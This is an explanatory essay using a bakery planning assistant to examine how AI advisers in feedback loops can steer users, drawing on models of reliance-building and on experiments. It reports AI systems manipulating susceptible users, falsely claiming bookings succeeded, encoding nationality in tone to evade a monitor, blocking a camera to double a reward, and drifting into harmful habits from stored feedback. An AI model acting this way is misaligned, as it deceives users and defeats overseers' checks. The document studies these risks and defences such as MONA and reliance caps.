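If the baker tests more displays each week, her reports will show steady improvement while the shop stays the same. Adding a sentence that says how many displays she tested would help a good deal. With that number, the planner can subtract the expected 0.46 for ten equally good displays, or a smaller amount if the displays differ in quality. She could also test the winner again and report the new figure, which would average 1.0.

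Mistakes in the baker's reports of what she did distort the results in a different way. Suppose opening earlier would add 200 dollars a week, but she oversleeps in 40% of the weeks in which she reports having done it. The planner will see an average gain of 120 dollars and may drop a good idea. Repairs she doesn't report can make an idea look better than it is. If a new dough fails to rise, and she saves it with an extra hour near the oven but reports only that the bread sold well, the planner will credit the recipe. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics system, TORL-VLA, that does not credit a success after a human takeover to the robot's earlier actions. It can do this because it records the takeover, whereas the planner has no record of a repair unless the baker types one.

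She may also want a particular answer. For example, she might want Saturdays off, even though closing that day would cost the shop 400 dollars a week. If she leaves a few large Saturday orders out of her reports, the loss looks like 100 dollars, and the planner may well suggest closing. She can then show her business partner the recommendation as neutral advice, although she determined it by choosing what to report. This can happen even if the planner makes no reasoning errors.

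Even an honest baker cannot report the result of a suggestion she refused. De Véricourt and Gurkan, as summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, studied a decision maker who sees how well a machine performed only when she acts, as when a doctor learns the truth about a growth only by taking a biopsy. They found that in some cases a rational decision maker never learns how accurate the machine is and continues indefinitely to overrule it some of the time.

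### Whether the human filter makes the loop safe

The argument for the filter is that the planner can act only through the baker, and she won't do what she recognises as harmful. If it suggests relabelling old flour, she will refuse, whereas a program would have printed the labels. She may also have information that the planner lacks. For example, Alibaba's packers sometimes used smaller boxes than the software recommended, because it didn't account for which items fold or compress.

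People are less reliable at choosing which advice to refuse. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71.24% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.77%. Their overrides did help with products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little historical data. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites evidence that people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when their insight is less valuable.

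People often follow wrong advice. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that people were more likely to comply with an AI's wrong answers when it was overconfident, and less likely when its stated confidence was accurate. In an experiment on treating sepsis, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI wrongly warned participants against high-quality treatment plans, and the share choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so participants in that experiment did little to separate the two. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension experiment, participants adopted only part of the difference between the portfolios that an AI recommended. Differences in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, had no detectable effect on what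 they chose, so partial compliance weakened the advice without reliably selecting its better parts.

A suggestion can still influence a person who refuses it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Oberman also points out that even if a person is free to ignore advice in each exchange, their readiness to do so can change over many exchanges.

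The filter is weakest against plans that come back after each refusal. Suppose the baker wrongly accepts 3% of bad proposals, and the planner reworks a bad one each time she turns it down. If her judgements are independent, the chance that she accepts at least one version in twenty is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

At one version a week, twenty versions take nearly five months, while a software agent with a human approver could get through them in a day. Asking the planner to revise the plan until she is happy with it has the same effect, even if the planner doesn't intend it.

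Independence between versions is a strong assumption, and the actual risk can be lower or higher than it implies. A baker who remembers why she refused the first version should judge the second more accurately. If her error rate halves with each new version, the total chance of a mistake stays below 6% however many she sees. But the planner also learns from her objections. If it uses them to make each version twice as likely to get past her, it has a 68% chance of succeeding within five versions. A simple defence is to reject the idea itself after the third version, which keeps the chance to about 9% if her error rate stays at its original level.

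Judging steps one at a time can also create harm that neither the plan nor her habits would have caused. The double batch made sense until she dropped the half-price sale. If she had accepted or refused the two steps together, still saying yes 60% of the time, the shop would have made 1,060 dollars a week on average instead of 964. Her right to refuse protects her more when she judges dependent steps as a whole plan. She would still have to notice that the steps depend on each other, which is harder when they are weeks apart, as the second oven and the hotel's order might be.

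The baker's best protection may be information she never types, because a planner can adapt to a refusal only if it can predict it. Suppose the hotel manager tells her that the hotel will close in spring. She then turns down a second oven, which every earlier report had made look like a good investment. The planner could not have known from the transcript to word its proposal differently.

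## How reliance on the planner changes over repeated rounds

So far the baker has followed three in five suggestions each week. In practice that share would probably change. She may stop checking the advice if it keeps working, or stop asking for it after a few failures. A planner rewarded for her approval could gain by getting her to follow more of its suggestions, and whether that is worth the effort depends on how many rounds it is likely to have with her.

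### A share of behaviour that moves

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person's adherence to advice as fixed. Oberman lets it change from round to round, partly in response to the adviser's messages. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

The model has two equations. The first is a mixture of advice and habit like Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's, with ε_t as the share of behaviour that follows the advice in round t. It gives the chances for the next state of the world:

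x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t).

T₀ gives the probability of each outcome when the person acts on their own habits, and D gives it when the person follows message m_t. The adviser has no effect when ε is 0, and when ε is 1 it acts through the person as directly as a software agent acts through a program.

The second equation describes how reliance changes:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t) (1 − ε_t).

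Between rounds, a fraction δ of the person's existing reliance fades. Each message shifts to the planner a fraction η of the decisions that the person still makes alone. If the baker relies on the planner for 20% of her decisions, a message with η = 0.01 adds 1% of the other 80%, or 0.8 percentage points. If the planner sent such a message every round, her reliance would eventually approach η/(η + δ). That is 100% if nothing fades, but 17% if 5% of her reliance fades between rounds.

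### Why building reliance is an investment

In each round the adviser either answers, giving the most helpful reply and leaving η at zero, or cultivates, sending a message that is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. For example, the baker's planner might devote half its reply to how well it and the baker work together, leaving less room to discuss the half loaves.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval. A message that cultivates reliance lowers approval by c in the round when the adviser sends it. But someone who already defers to the adviser questions the same answer less and rates it higher, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every round. Oberman compares this to firms that charge low prices to win customers who will later find it costly to leave.

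Whether the investment pays depends on patience. Let γ be the discount per round, so that approval one round from now is worth γ times as much as approval today. Suppose reliance starts at zero, where a cultivating message has the most behaviour left to convert. The message adds η to reliance in the next round, which is worth αη in approval then and γαη today. One round later, a fraction 1 − δ of the added reliance remains, and the adviser discounts it once more. Over an endless relationship, the message brings back

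αηγ [1 + γ(1 − δ) + γ²(1 − δ)² + …] = αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

It breaks even when this equals the cost c. Multiplying out gives αηγ = c − cγ(1 − δ), and solving for γ gives the patience threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

At or below the threshold, the best policy is to answer every time. Above it, the first cultivating message gains more reward than it gives up. Armstrong suspected in 2012 that a tool's calculation would favour plans that bring people back to it, and this formula gives conditions under which an adviser rewarded by approval would do something similar.

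### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman's numerical example sets α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading, so the threshold discount is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a discount of 0.95 is above this threshold. It gives up 0.1 by sending a first cultivating message and eventually gains 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19.

However, the gains from cultivating take time to exceed the initial loss. If the relationship ends after 15 rounds, a message in the first round can raise approval in only 14 later ones, for a total gain of 0.097. That is less than the loss from sending it, so the optimal adviser never cultivates. With 16 rounds, the gain is 0.102, which is enough to make cultivating worthwhile.

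The difference between 15 and 16 rounds is less dramatic than it sounds. In a 16-round session, the adviser gains 0.002 by sending a single cultivating message, and reliance rises to 1%. Applying the same formulas to longer sessions shows how much further it would go:

| Rounds in the session | Cultivating messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 26 | 9 | 9% |
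| 52 | 28 | 25% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The adviser cultivates reliance only at the start. It stops once so little independent behaviour remains that another message isn't worth sending. In a relationship with no end, a more patient adviser stops later. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would stop when reliance reaches about 90%.

With these numbers, a planner scored only on the baker's twelve weeks would not score higher by cultivating. If she ran the loop for a year and the score covered the whole year, the planner would cultivate for the first 28 weeks.

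### What a check, a cap and a reset each limit

Suppose a developer checks before release that users rely on the planner very little, and that no single message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance. The planner will always pass the second check, because a message affects only the share of behaviour that follows advice, but that share can rise over repeated rounds. Oberman proves that no useful limit on the eventual loss can depend only on reliance at release, without accounting for how patient the adviser is.

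The baker might cap reliance on the planner throughout, for instance by letting it determine no more than one decision in ten. Oberman measures what this protects by asking what a person could still secure if the adviser sent the worst possible messages. In his example, each round offers a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing, and the adviser always recommends the easy one. With reliance capped at ε, the person can guarantee 1 − ε per round, so a 10% cap preserves at least 0.9. By this standard, a person who automatically follows a benevolent adviser has still lost control, because they could not resist if the advice turned bad.

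His limit for the general case is much looser, and with a discount factor of 0.95 it is useful only if the cap is below 5%. A cap also lets the planner build reliance up to the permitted level, and it cannot reverse a permanent change. If the planner advised the baker to sell the shop every week and she had a 10% chance of complying each time, the probability that she still owned it after twelve weeks would be 0.9¹², or 28%.

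A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. In the numerical example, where reliance starts at zero, resetting it every 15 rounds removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate it. A reset doesn't cap reliance within a session, so reliance can still be high if the person is trusting from the start or the adviser builds it quickly for some other reason. The session length at which the adviser starts to gain from cultivating reliance depends heavily on η. If each cultivating message converted 10% of independent behaviour instead of 1%, the adviser would gain in a session of only three rounds.

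The memory wipe that Oberman describes as a reset would delete the transcript but not the baker's habit of relying on the planner. A developer could still get some of the benefit by scoring each 15-round session separately, because the planner would then gain nothing from reliance that carried over into the next session. However, her reliance could keep growing by accident, and nothing would reset it.

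### Rounds a day and rounds a week

The threshold is measured in rounds, however long each one lasts. Suppose a developer trains a planner on the total approval from fifty messages and weights each message's approval at 0.95 times the one before. The planner has the same incentive whether the messages take an hour or a year.

The result changes if the planner discounts by calendar time. Oberman doesn't work out this case, and these figures come from putting different schedules into his formulas. With a discount of 0.95 per day and one round a day, the planner is above the threshold of 0.909. With one round a week, its discount per round is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, and cultivating is no longer worthwhile. Even rounds two days apart would put the planner below the threshold, because 0.95² is 0.9025.

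Fading works in the same direction. If 5% of the baker's reliance fades between daily rounds, the threshold rises to 0.1/0.105, or about 0.952, and a planner with a discount of 0.95 just loses its incentive. In a weekly loop, the same daily fading removes 30% of her reliance between rounds. The threshold would then be 1.25, which no discount can reach, so even a planner that valued future rounds as much as the current one would simply answer. With these values of α, c and η, every planner would simply answer if at least 10% of her reliance faded between rounds, which in a weekly loop takes about 1.5% a day.

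These calculations assume that one message builds the same amount of reliance at any pace, which may be wrong. A baker who follows Monday's plan until Sunday has had seven days of practice at following the planner. If each day converts 1% of her remaining independent behaviour into reliance, a weekly message converts 6.8%, the threshold drops to 0.60, and cultivating reliance becomes worthwhile again.

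| Schedule | Discount per round | Threshold | Does cultivating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, no fading | 0.95 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Daily, 5% fades each day | 0.95 | 0.952 | No |
| Weekly, no fading | 0.70 | 0.91 | No |
| Weekly, 5% fades each day | 0.70 | 1.25 | No |
| Weekly, no fading, habit grows with each day of following | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes |

A slow loop therefore removes the incentive to cultivate reliance only if the planner discounts by time and the baker's reliance either grows with the number of messages or fades noticeably between them. A weekly planner that shapes everything she does between Mondays could have as much reason to cultivate her reliance as a daily one.

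### What the model leaves out

The planner in this model maximises only approval. Models trained on user feedback come closest to this, but a planner trained to be right about half loaves might not have that goal.

People in the model either comply or do what they would have done anyway. They never use what they hear to form a different plan, as the baker would if a suggestion to bake a bigger batch prompted her to raise her price. Their wishes never change, although twelve weeks of advice about sales might lead the baker to care more about them. Oberman also leaves lost skill for later work. A baker who hasn't planned a week by herself for a year may plan badly, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore the ability.

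Good and bad advice also build reliance equally in the model. This is a deliberate choice, made to get guarantees that hold regardless of the advice's quality, but a real baker whose sales fell three weeks running would probably start ignoring the planner. The values of α, c and η are illustrative, so the 15-round limit is not a recommendation for real products.

### How often people hand over decisions

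*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 to see how much people defer in practice. A small model screened out conversations where the question of deference hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

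One scale measured how far users handed over actions that involve their own values, such as what to say to a partner. The others included dependence on the AI for daily functioning and treating it as an authority whose judgement outranks one's own. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over value-laden actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
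| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In Anthropic's chart, the figure for business and finance, which would include the baker's questions, was about 1.2%.

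Some of these conversations were planning loops much like hers. In one cluster, users asked what to send to a romantic interest and received exact wording with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". They sent the message more or less unchanged and came back for the next step, continuing for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. When users delegated actions this way, how much they delegated usually stayed level through the conversation.

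That doesn't rule out growth over months, because Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations. To look for changes over time, they rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They could not identify the cause. For example, different people may have been giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to raise personal problems.

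According to Anthropic, users mostly gave up their judgement voluntarily, by asking Claude what to do, and Claude went along with it. This is a problem for Oberman's model, in which a plain answer builds no reliance. If ordinary helpful answers do build reliance, it will grow even if the planner has no incentive to encourage it.

### The same people over time

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, followed individuals instead. They counted how often people asked an AI for a verdict, a decision or a finished message on a personal matter, rather than for options or considerations to weigh themselves. They call this using the AI as an oracle, which is not what Armstrong means by the word. Fifty-two Americans donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

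The share of such requests rose steadily, and its correlation with the date was 0.80. Requests for a decision became more common, while requests for possible approaches became less common. Most of the donors hadn't noticed. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they gave the AI most often, and 23 said they used AI more than they would like. Such misjudgments matter for any cap based on the baker's own estimate of how much she relies on the planner.

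Only regular users could take part, and the models changed many times over those years, so the trend can't show that use itself deepens reliance. Donors who asked AI for advice daily deferred more than other donors. Asking more often may build reliance, or people inclined to defer may ask more often.

A randomised trial comes closer to measuring η. Participants talked for three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed whatever they said, a challenging one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from 1,015 participants and found that deferring requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The share rose significantly over the three weeks only with the sycophantic chatbot, but it also drifted upwards in the other groups, so the evidence that the trends differ is weak. There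 is clearer evidence that a chatbot's behaviour changes how much people defer to it, since the share of deferring requests was about one percentage point higher with both the sycophantic and challenging chatbots than with the balanced one.

In what appears to be the same trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that sycophancy also reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral chatbot. The shift came early and persisted. In Oberman's terms, this looks more like reliance that builds quickly and levels off as fading offsets further gains than like slow growth over dozens of rounds.

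Other month-long studies have mixed results. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of coded behaviour in their conversations, while their independent thinking stayed at around 7%. Growing agreement with an AI that is usually right may simply be learning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the trial did not randomise how much they used it.

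### Whether building reliance costs approval

Oberman's threshold is above zero only because a cultivating message loses some approval at first. If that loss, c, were zero, the threshold would be zero, and any planner that expected even one more round would gain by cultivating. Neither a weekly pace nor a 15-round limit would then remove the incentive.

Some evidence suggests that answers that encourage reliance lose little immediate approval, or even gain some. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe risk received more thumbs up than average. Because those ratings cover whole conversations, we can't tell from them whether the answers pleased people at once or whether reliant people rate everything higher (α in the model). Cheng and colleagues asked 200 crowdworkers to choose between answers that decided for the user and answers from models retrained to leave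 the judgement to the user. The crowdworkers preferred the answers that decided for the user, although they thought the others would better help them develop their own interpretation.

Training does not necessarily pass this preference on. Sharma and colleagues took up to 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts and scored them with a model trained to rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring responses barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Developers can also train against sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that found it in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then created training data on relationship guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and measured a sycophancy rate on that subject half that of Opus 4.6.

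A slow loop could also make cultivating reliance less rewarding for the planner by delaying the rating. A chat user usually gives a thumbs up before acting on the advice, but the baker could rate Monday's plan on Sunday, after seeing the sales. In Sharma and colleagues' data, ratings were below average in conversations where users showed signs of regretting what they had done on the AI's advice, but above average where users had acted on a false belief and still held it. Rating on Sunday would therefore penalise a flattering but useless plan only if the baker could tell that the plan had caused a bad week.

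## Experiments on models in feedback loops

The baker's reports can change later advice within the same conversation, through stored notes, or through retraining. Researchers have tested all three routes, usually with other models playing the users. Retraining has produced the clearest cases of models learning to steer the users whose reports they receive.

### Revising a plan within a conversation

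To steer anyone over several rounds, a planner has to take in feedback and keep working towards a goal. Models do both unevenly.

*Seq@K* (2026) tests models by giving them feedback after each failed attempt. Some coding models resubmitted the same failed program. Others addressed the feedback but broke a requirement that their previous attempt had met. A planner might similarly drop the loyalty card but forget that the baker wants her Saturdays free. In a four-turn example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B gradually exceeded its word limit as conflicting style requests accumulated. It returned to the limit as soon as someone repeated the original instructions.

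A planner may do badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's actual result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result it would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose random suggestions would bring the bakery 4,000 dollars a week, the planner's full ability would bring 4,400, and the shop actually makes 4,300. The planner's goal-directedness is then 0.75.

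To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on the separate parts of a task and calculated how well each model should do on the whole task. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements with random errors. It could measure each block as often as it liked. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

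A planner with this habit would rarely ask the baker to test a loaf twice, so it would be poor at the deliberate probing that a closed-loop policy requires. But developers have since replaced all eight models, and the test measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that seems to put little effort into towers may be pursuing something else that its training rewarded, such as finishing quickly. In a follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent handled tasks with intermediate goals well, but irrelevant goal-like cues affected its behaviour.

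### Notes that outlast the conversation

Stored notes can change a planner's behaviour without changing its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, a patient had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

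In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose whatever had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the stored record of past feedback, none of the seven models tested ever did so. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a bad precedent, but not how often such precedents arise.

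One arose in a longer simulation, in which a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This was a single run, but it shows that a harmful habit can start with one report. If the baker wrote one delighted message after a half-price day, her planner might start suggesting half-price days as a way to please her.

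The records can do harm even when they contain no customer ratings. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise what had worked over three rounds of ordinary software problems. When given these notes, the agent refused 54% of requests for harmful code, down from 99%. Telling it to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 67%. In the 40 cases, a similar instruction reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

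A planner can also record a user's opinion in its notes as fact. Suppose the baker remarks in week two that students never buy rye bread. If the planner agrees and writes this down, it may rule out a stall near the college in week nine, when it can no longer see the original remark. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls this persistent sycophancy and provides 1,600 multi-turn tasks for measuring it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models repeat a user's stored biases when the question calls for an objective answer and nobody is pressing them to agree. The notes in its tests contain the user's strong beliefs, identity details, or claims to expertise.

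*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and concluded that such systems may increase sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares memory systems with both no memory and the full history, which could help locate the fault. A full transcript would show that the baker was guessing about the students, but a one-line summary might not.

### Short-sighted learners that act for later rounds

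Selecting short-sighted planners by their total long-run reward can favour habits whose benefits come only later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this effect in very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

In one experiment, a learner chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both that move and its previous one. If it defects, it gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates therefore scores 0 per round, and one that always defects scores −0.5. Learners trained to value only the present round defected, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often came to cooperate, although the reward was the same and each was still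 trained to value only the present round.

This could happen even without selection. Q-learning with no weight on future rewards cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

The proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit the next. A developer could similarly assign each planner to a different shop every Monday. Swapping learners largely removed the problem in the simple tests, but it didn't work in a simulated news service, where selection among learners made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

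### When two users in a hundred can be won over

Language models trained on simple user ratings can learn to influence users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly had a model converse with simulated users and then retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and used four kinds of conversation.

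| Conversation | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful desire | Supporting the desire | Encourage it, even with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about a harmful action | The user taking the action | Leave out its drawbacks |
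| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. The conversations about an uncertain action most resemble the bakery's loop, because the user acts on the advice and the result affects later ratings. But the simulated users always had a good experience if they took the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

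The researchers also ran a version in which only some users were easy to influence. In the conversations about harmful desires, they gave these users profiles suggesting gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and had them reward encouragement. The other users had profiles describing independent people and didn't reward it. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

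Suppose encouragement gains one point from each of two users and loses one from each of the other 98. Encouraging everyone loses 96 points, but encouraging only those two gains 2, so a model that can tell the users apart does best by treating them differently. The effect remained when the profiles no longer described the susceptible users as gullible, so the model didn't need an explicit label to do this.

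Ordinary safety checks can miss how a model treats a small group of susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer could find that a planner gives sound advice to nearly every shopkeeper and still not know how it treats one who badly wants reassurance.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. It stopped the false claims of success in the booking conversations, but the model then began discouraging users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A planner that loses approval whenever an idea fails could likewise learn to discourage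 the baker from trying new loaves.

These models had conversations of one or two turns and did not learn to plan over months. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiment shows that short-term ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not whether models would learn to slowly cultivate reliance, as Oberman's model predicts.

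### A million real prompts

Meta has tried retraining a chatbot on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million past messages to predict hearts, then used its predictions as part of the reward for two versions of the chatbot. A third version had no reward for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

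| | No reward for hearts | Moderate reward | Strong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Share of replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The retrained chatbots said goodbye more often, and the one with the strong reward sometimes did so in every message. Both also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

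This is almost the opposite of cultivating reliance. A heart reaction rewards a single message, so a pleasant goodbye can earn more reward than a question that keeps the user talking. Favoring goodbyes would still harm a planning loop, because a planner that stops asking questions gets worse reports. Han and colleagues suggest that later work could reward trust or users' continued use of the service. Rewarding continued use would increase the model's incentive to keep people coming back.

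Developers could try to train models only on reactions that clearly judge the result. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns on the job from simulated users. Its feedback system checks that a reaction is a clear verdict before scoring it, and excludes sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort. This check would discard a heart sent only to say goodbye, but it would still count a sincere compliment from a baker whom the planner had misled.

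### Approval in place of later results

Another approach is to change what the reward measures. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model's reward for each step combines its immediate result with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary training adds up the rewards from the whole sequence, so an early step can earn credit for what it makes possible. In MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", the reward for a step is

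r_now + r_approval,

and later results don't enter the calculation.

In the bakery, an experienced colleague could read Monday's plan and score how much it is likely to help over the coming months. Sunday's sales could count as the immediate result, but sales in the following weeks would not. The new flour would get its score on Monday instead of three months later. The planner could still use later reports to write new plans. The drawback is that training depends on how well the colleague can judge a plan in advance.

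Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass because they all had the same answer. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

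In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with concern, and decided accordingly. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decision, and the model did about as well as possible without that information.

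The third was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to hide the hole from the camera and then pushed in both, scoring twice. With MONA, the agent didn't block the camera, because doing so earned nothing at that step. When the overseer's estimates were very noisy, an agent that considered only one step failed to complete the task. It needed to plan somewhat further ahead, but not so far that it began blocking the camera.

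The protection disappeared when approval depended on what happened next. In another version of the loan test, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether that decision was right. The model being trained learned to write in a tone that the copy would interpret correctly, and nationality again affected the decisions. In the bakery, scoring Monday's plan by the following months' sales would bring back the same incentive.

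The delayed ratings that would help the baker catch flattery therefore have a drawback. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and others to catch flattery by showing overseers simulated outcomes, but they prefer to have overseers judge in advance and to deal with flattery by other methods.

MONA doesn't prevent flattery within a single message, and the planner still has a reason to win over whoever approves its plans. It would therefore help if someone other than the baker scored them. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about its paid raters, so it can't target their individual weaknesses as it can a user's.

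The method may also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players until they understood it after the game. Training with MONA probably wouldn't produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems more capable than those of their time, because people may not be able to judge such systems' plans by watching the results. They don't recommend it for the systems of their time, whose mistakes people could still catch by monitoring.

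### Seconds in the experiments, weeks in the bakery

A simulated user answers in seconds. Han and colleagues' real users reacted whenever they liked, but the researchers didn't vary the delay. None of these experiments compares the same loop at different speeds, so none measures whether a weekly pace makes steering less likely.

They do suggest that pace matters differently depending on how the report reaches the planner.

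| | Same conversation | Stored notes | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reports change the advice | The baker's | The baker's, or those of everyone the agent serves | Those of many users together |
| Reports involved in the experiments | One could be enough | One highly rated refund | A million messages in Meta's test |
| What could undo the change | Repeating the instructions | Correcting or deleting the note | Another round of training, or an older model |

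The customer-service agent's behaviour collapsed at round 60, which a loop with one round a week would take about fourteen months to reach. But a single rating caused the collapse, and the baker could send a similar one in her third week. Weekly rounds mean fewer chances a year for this to happen, and they give her more time between rounds to notice and delete the note.

It gives her much less protection from retraining. Meta's training data included 100,000 messages with hearts. If one message in a thousand has a heart, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages, which two million bakers writing once a week would send in a year. Each baker's loop would be slow, but the developer could still retrain the model as often as it liked.

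Simulated users also leave out what people do while they wait, such as thinking a suggestion over, asking a business partner about it, or coming to regret it. To measure the effect of pace, researchers would need to give the same planner to two groups of people, one reporting daily and the other weekly, and compare the groups both after equal numbers of rounds and after equal numbers of weeks. If the weekly group were steered less after equal numbers of weeks but not after equal numbers of rounds, the slower pace would only have postponed the effect.

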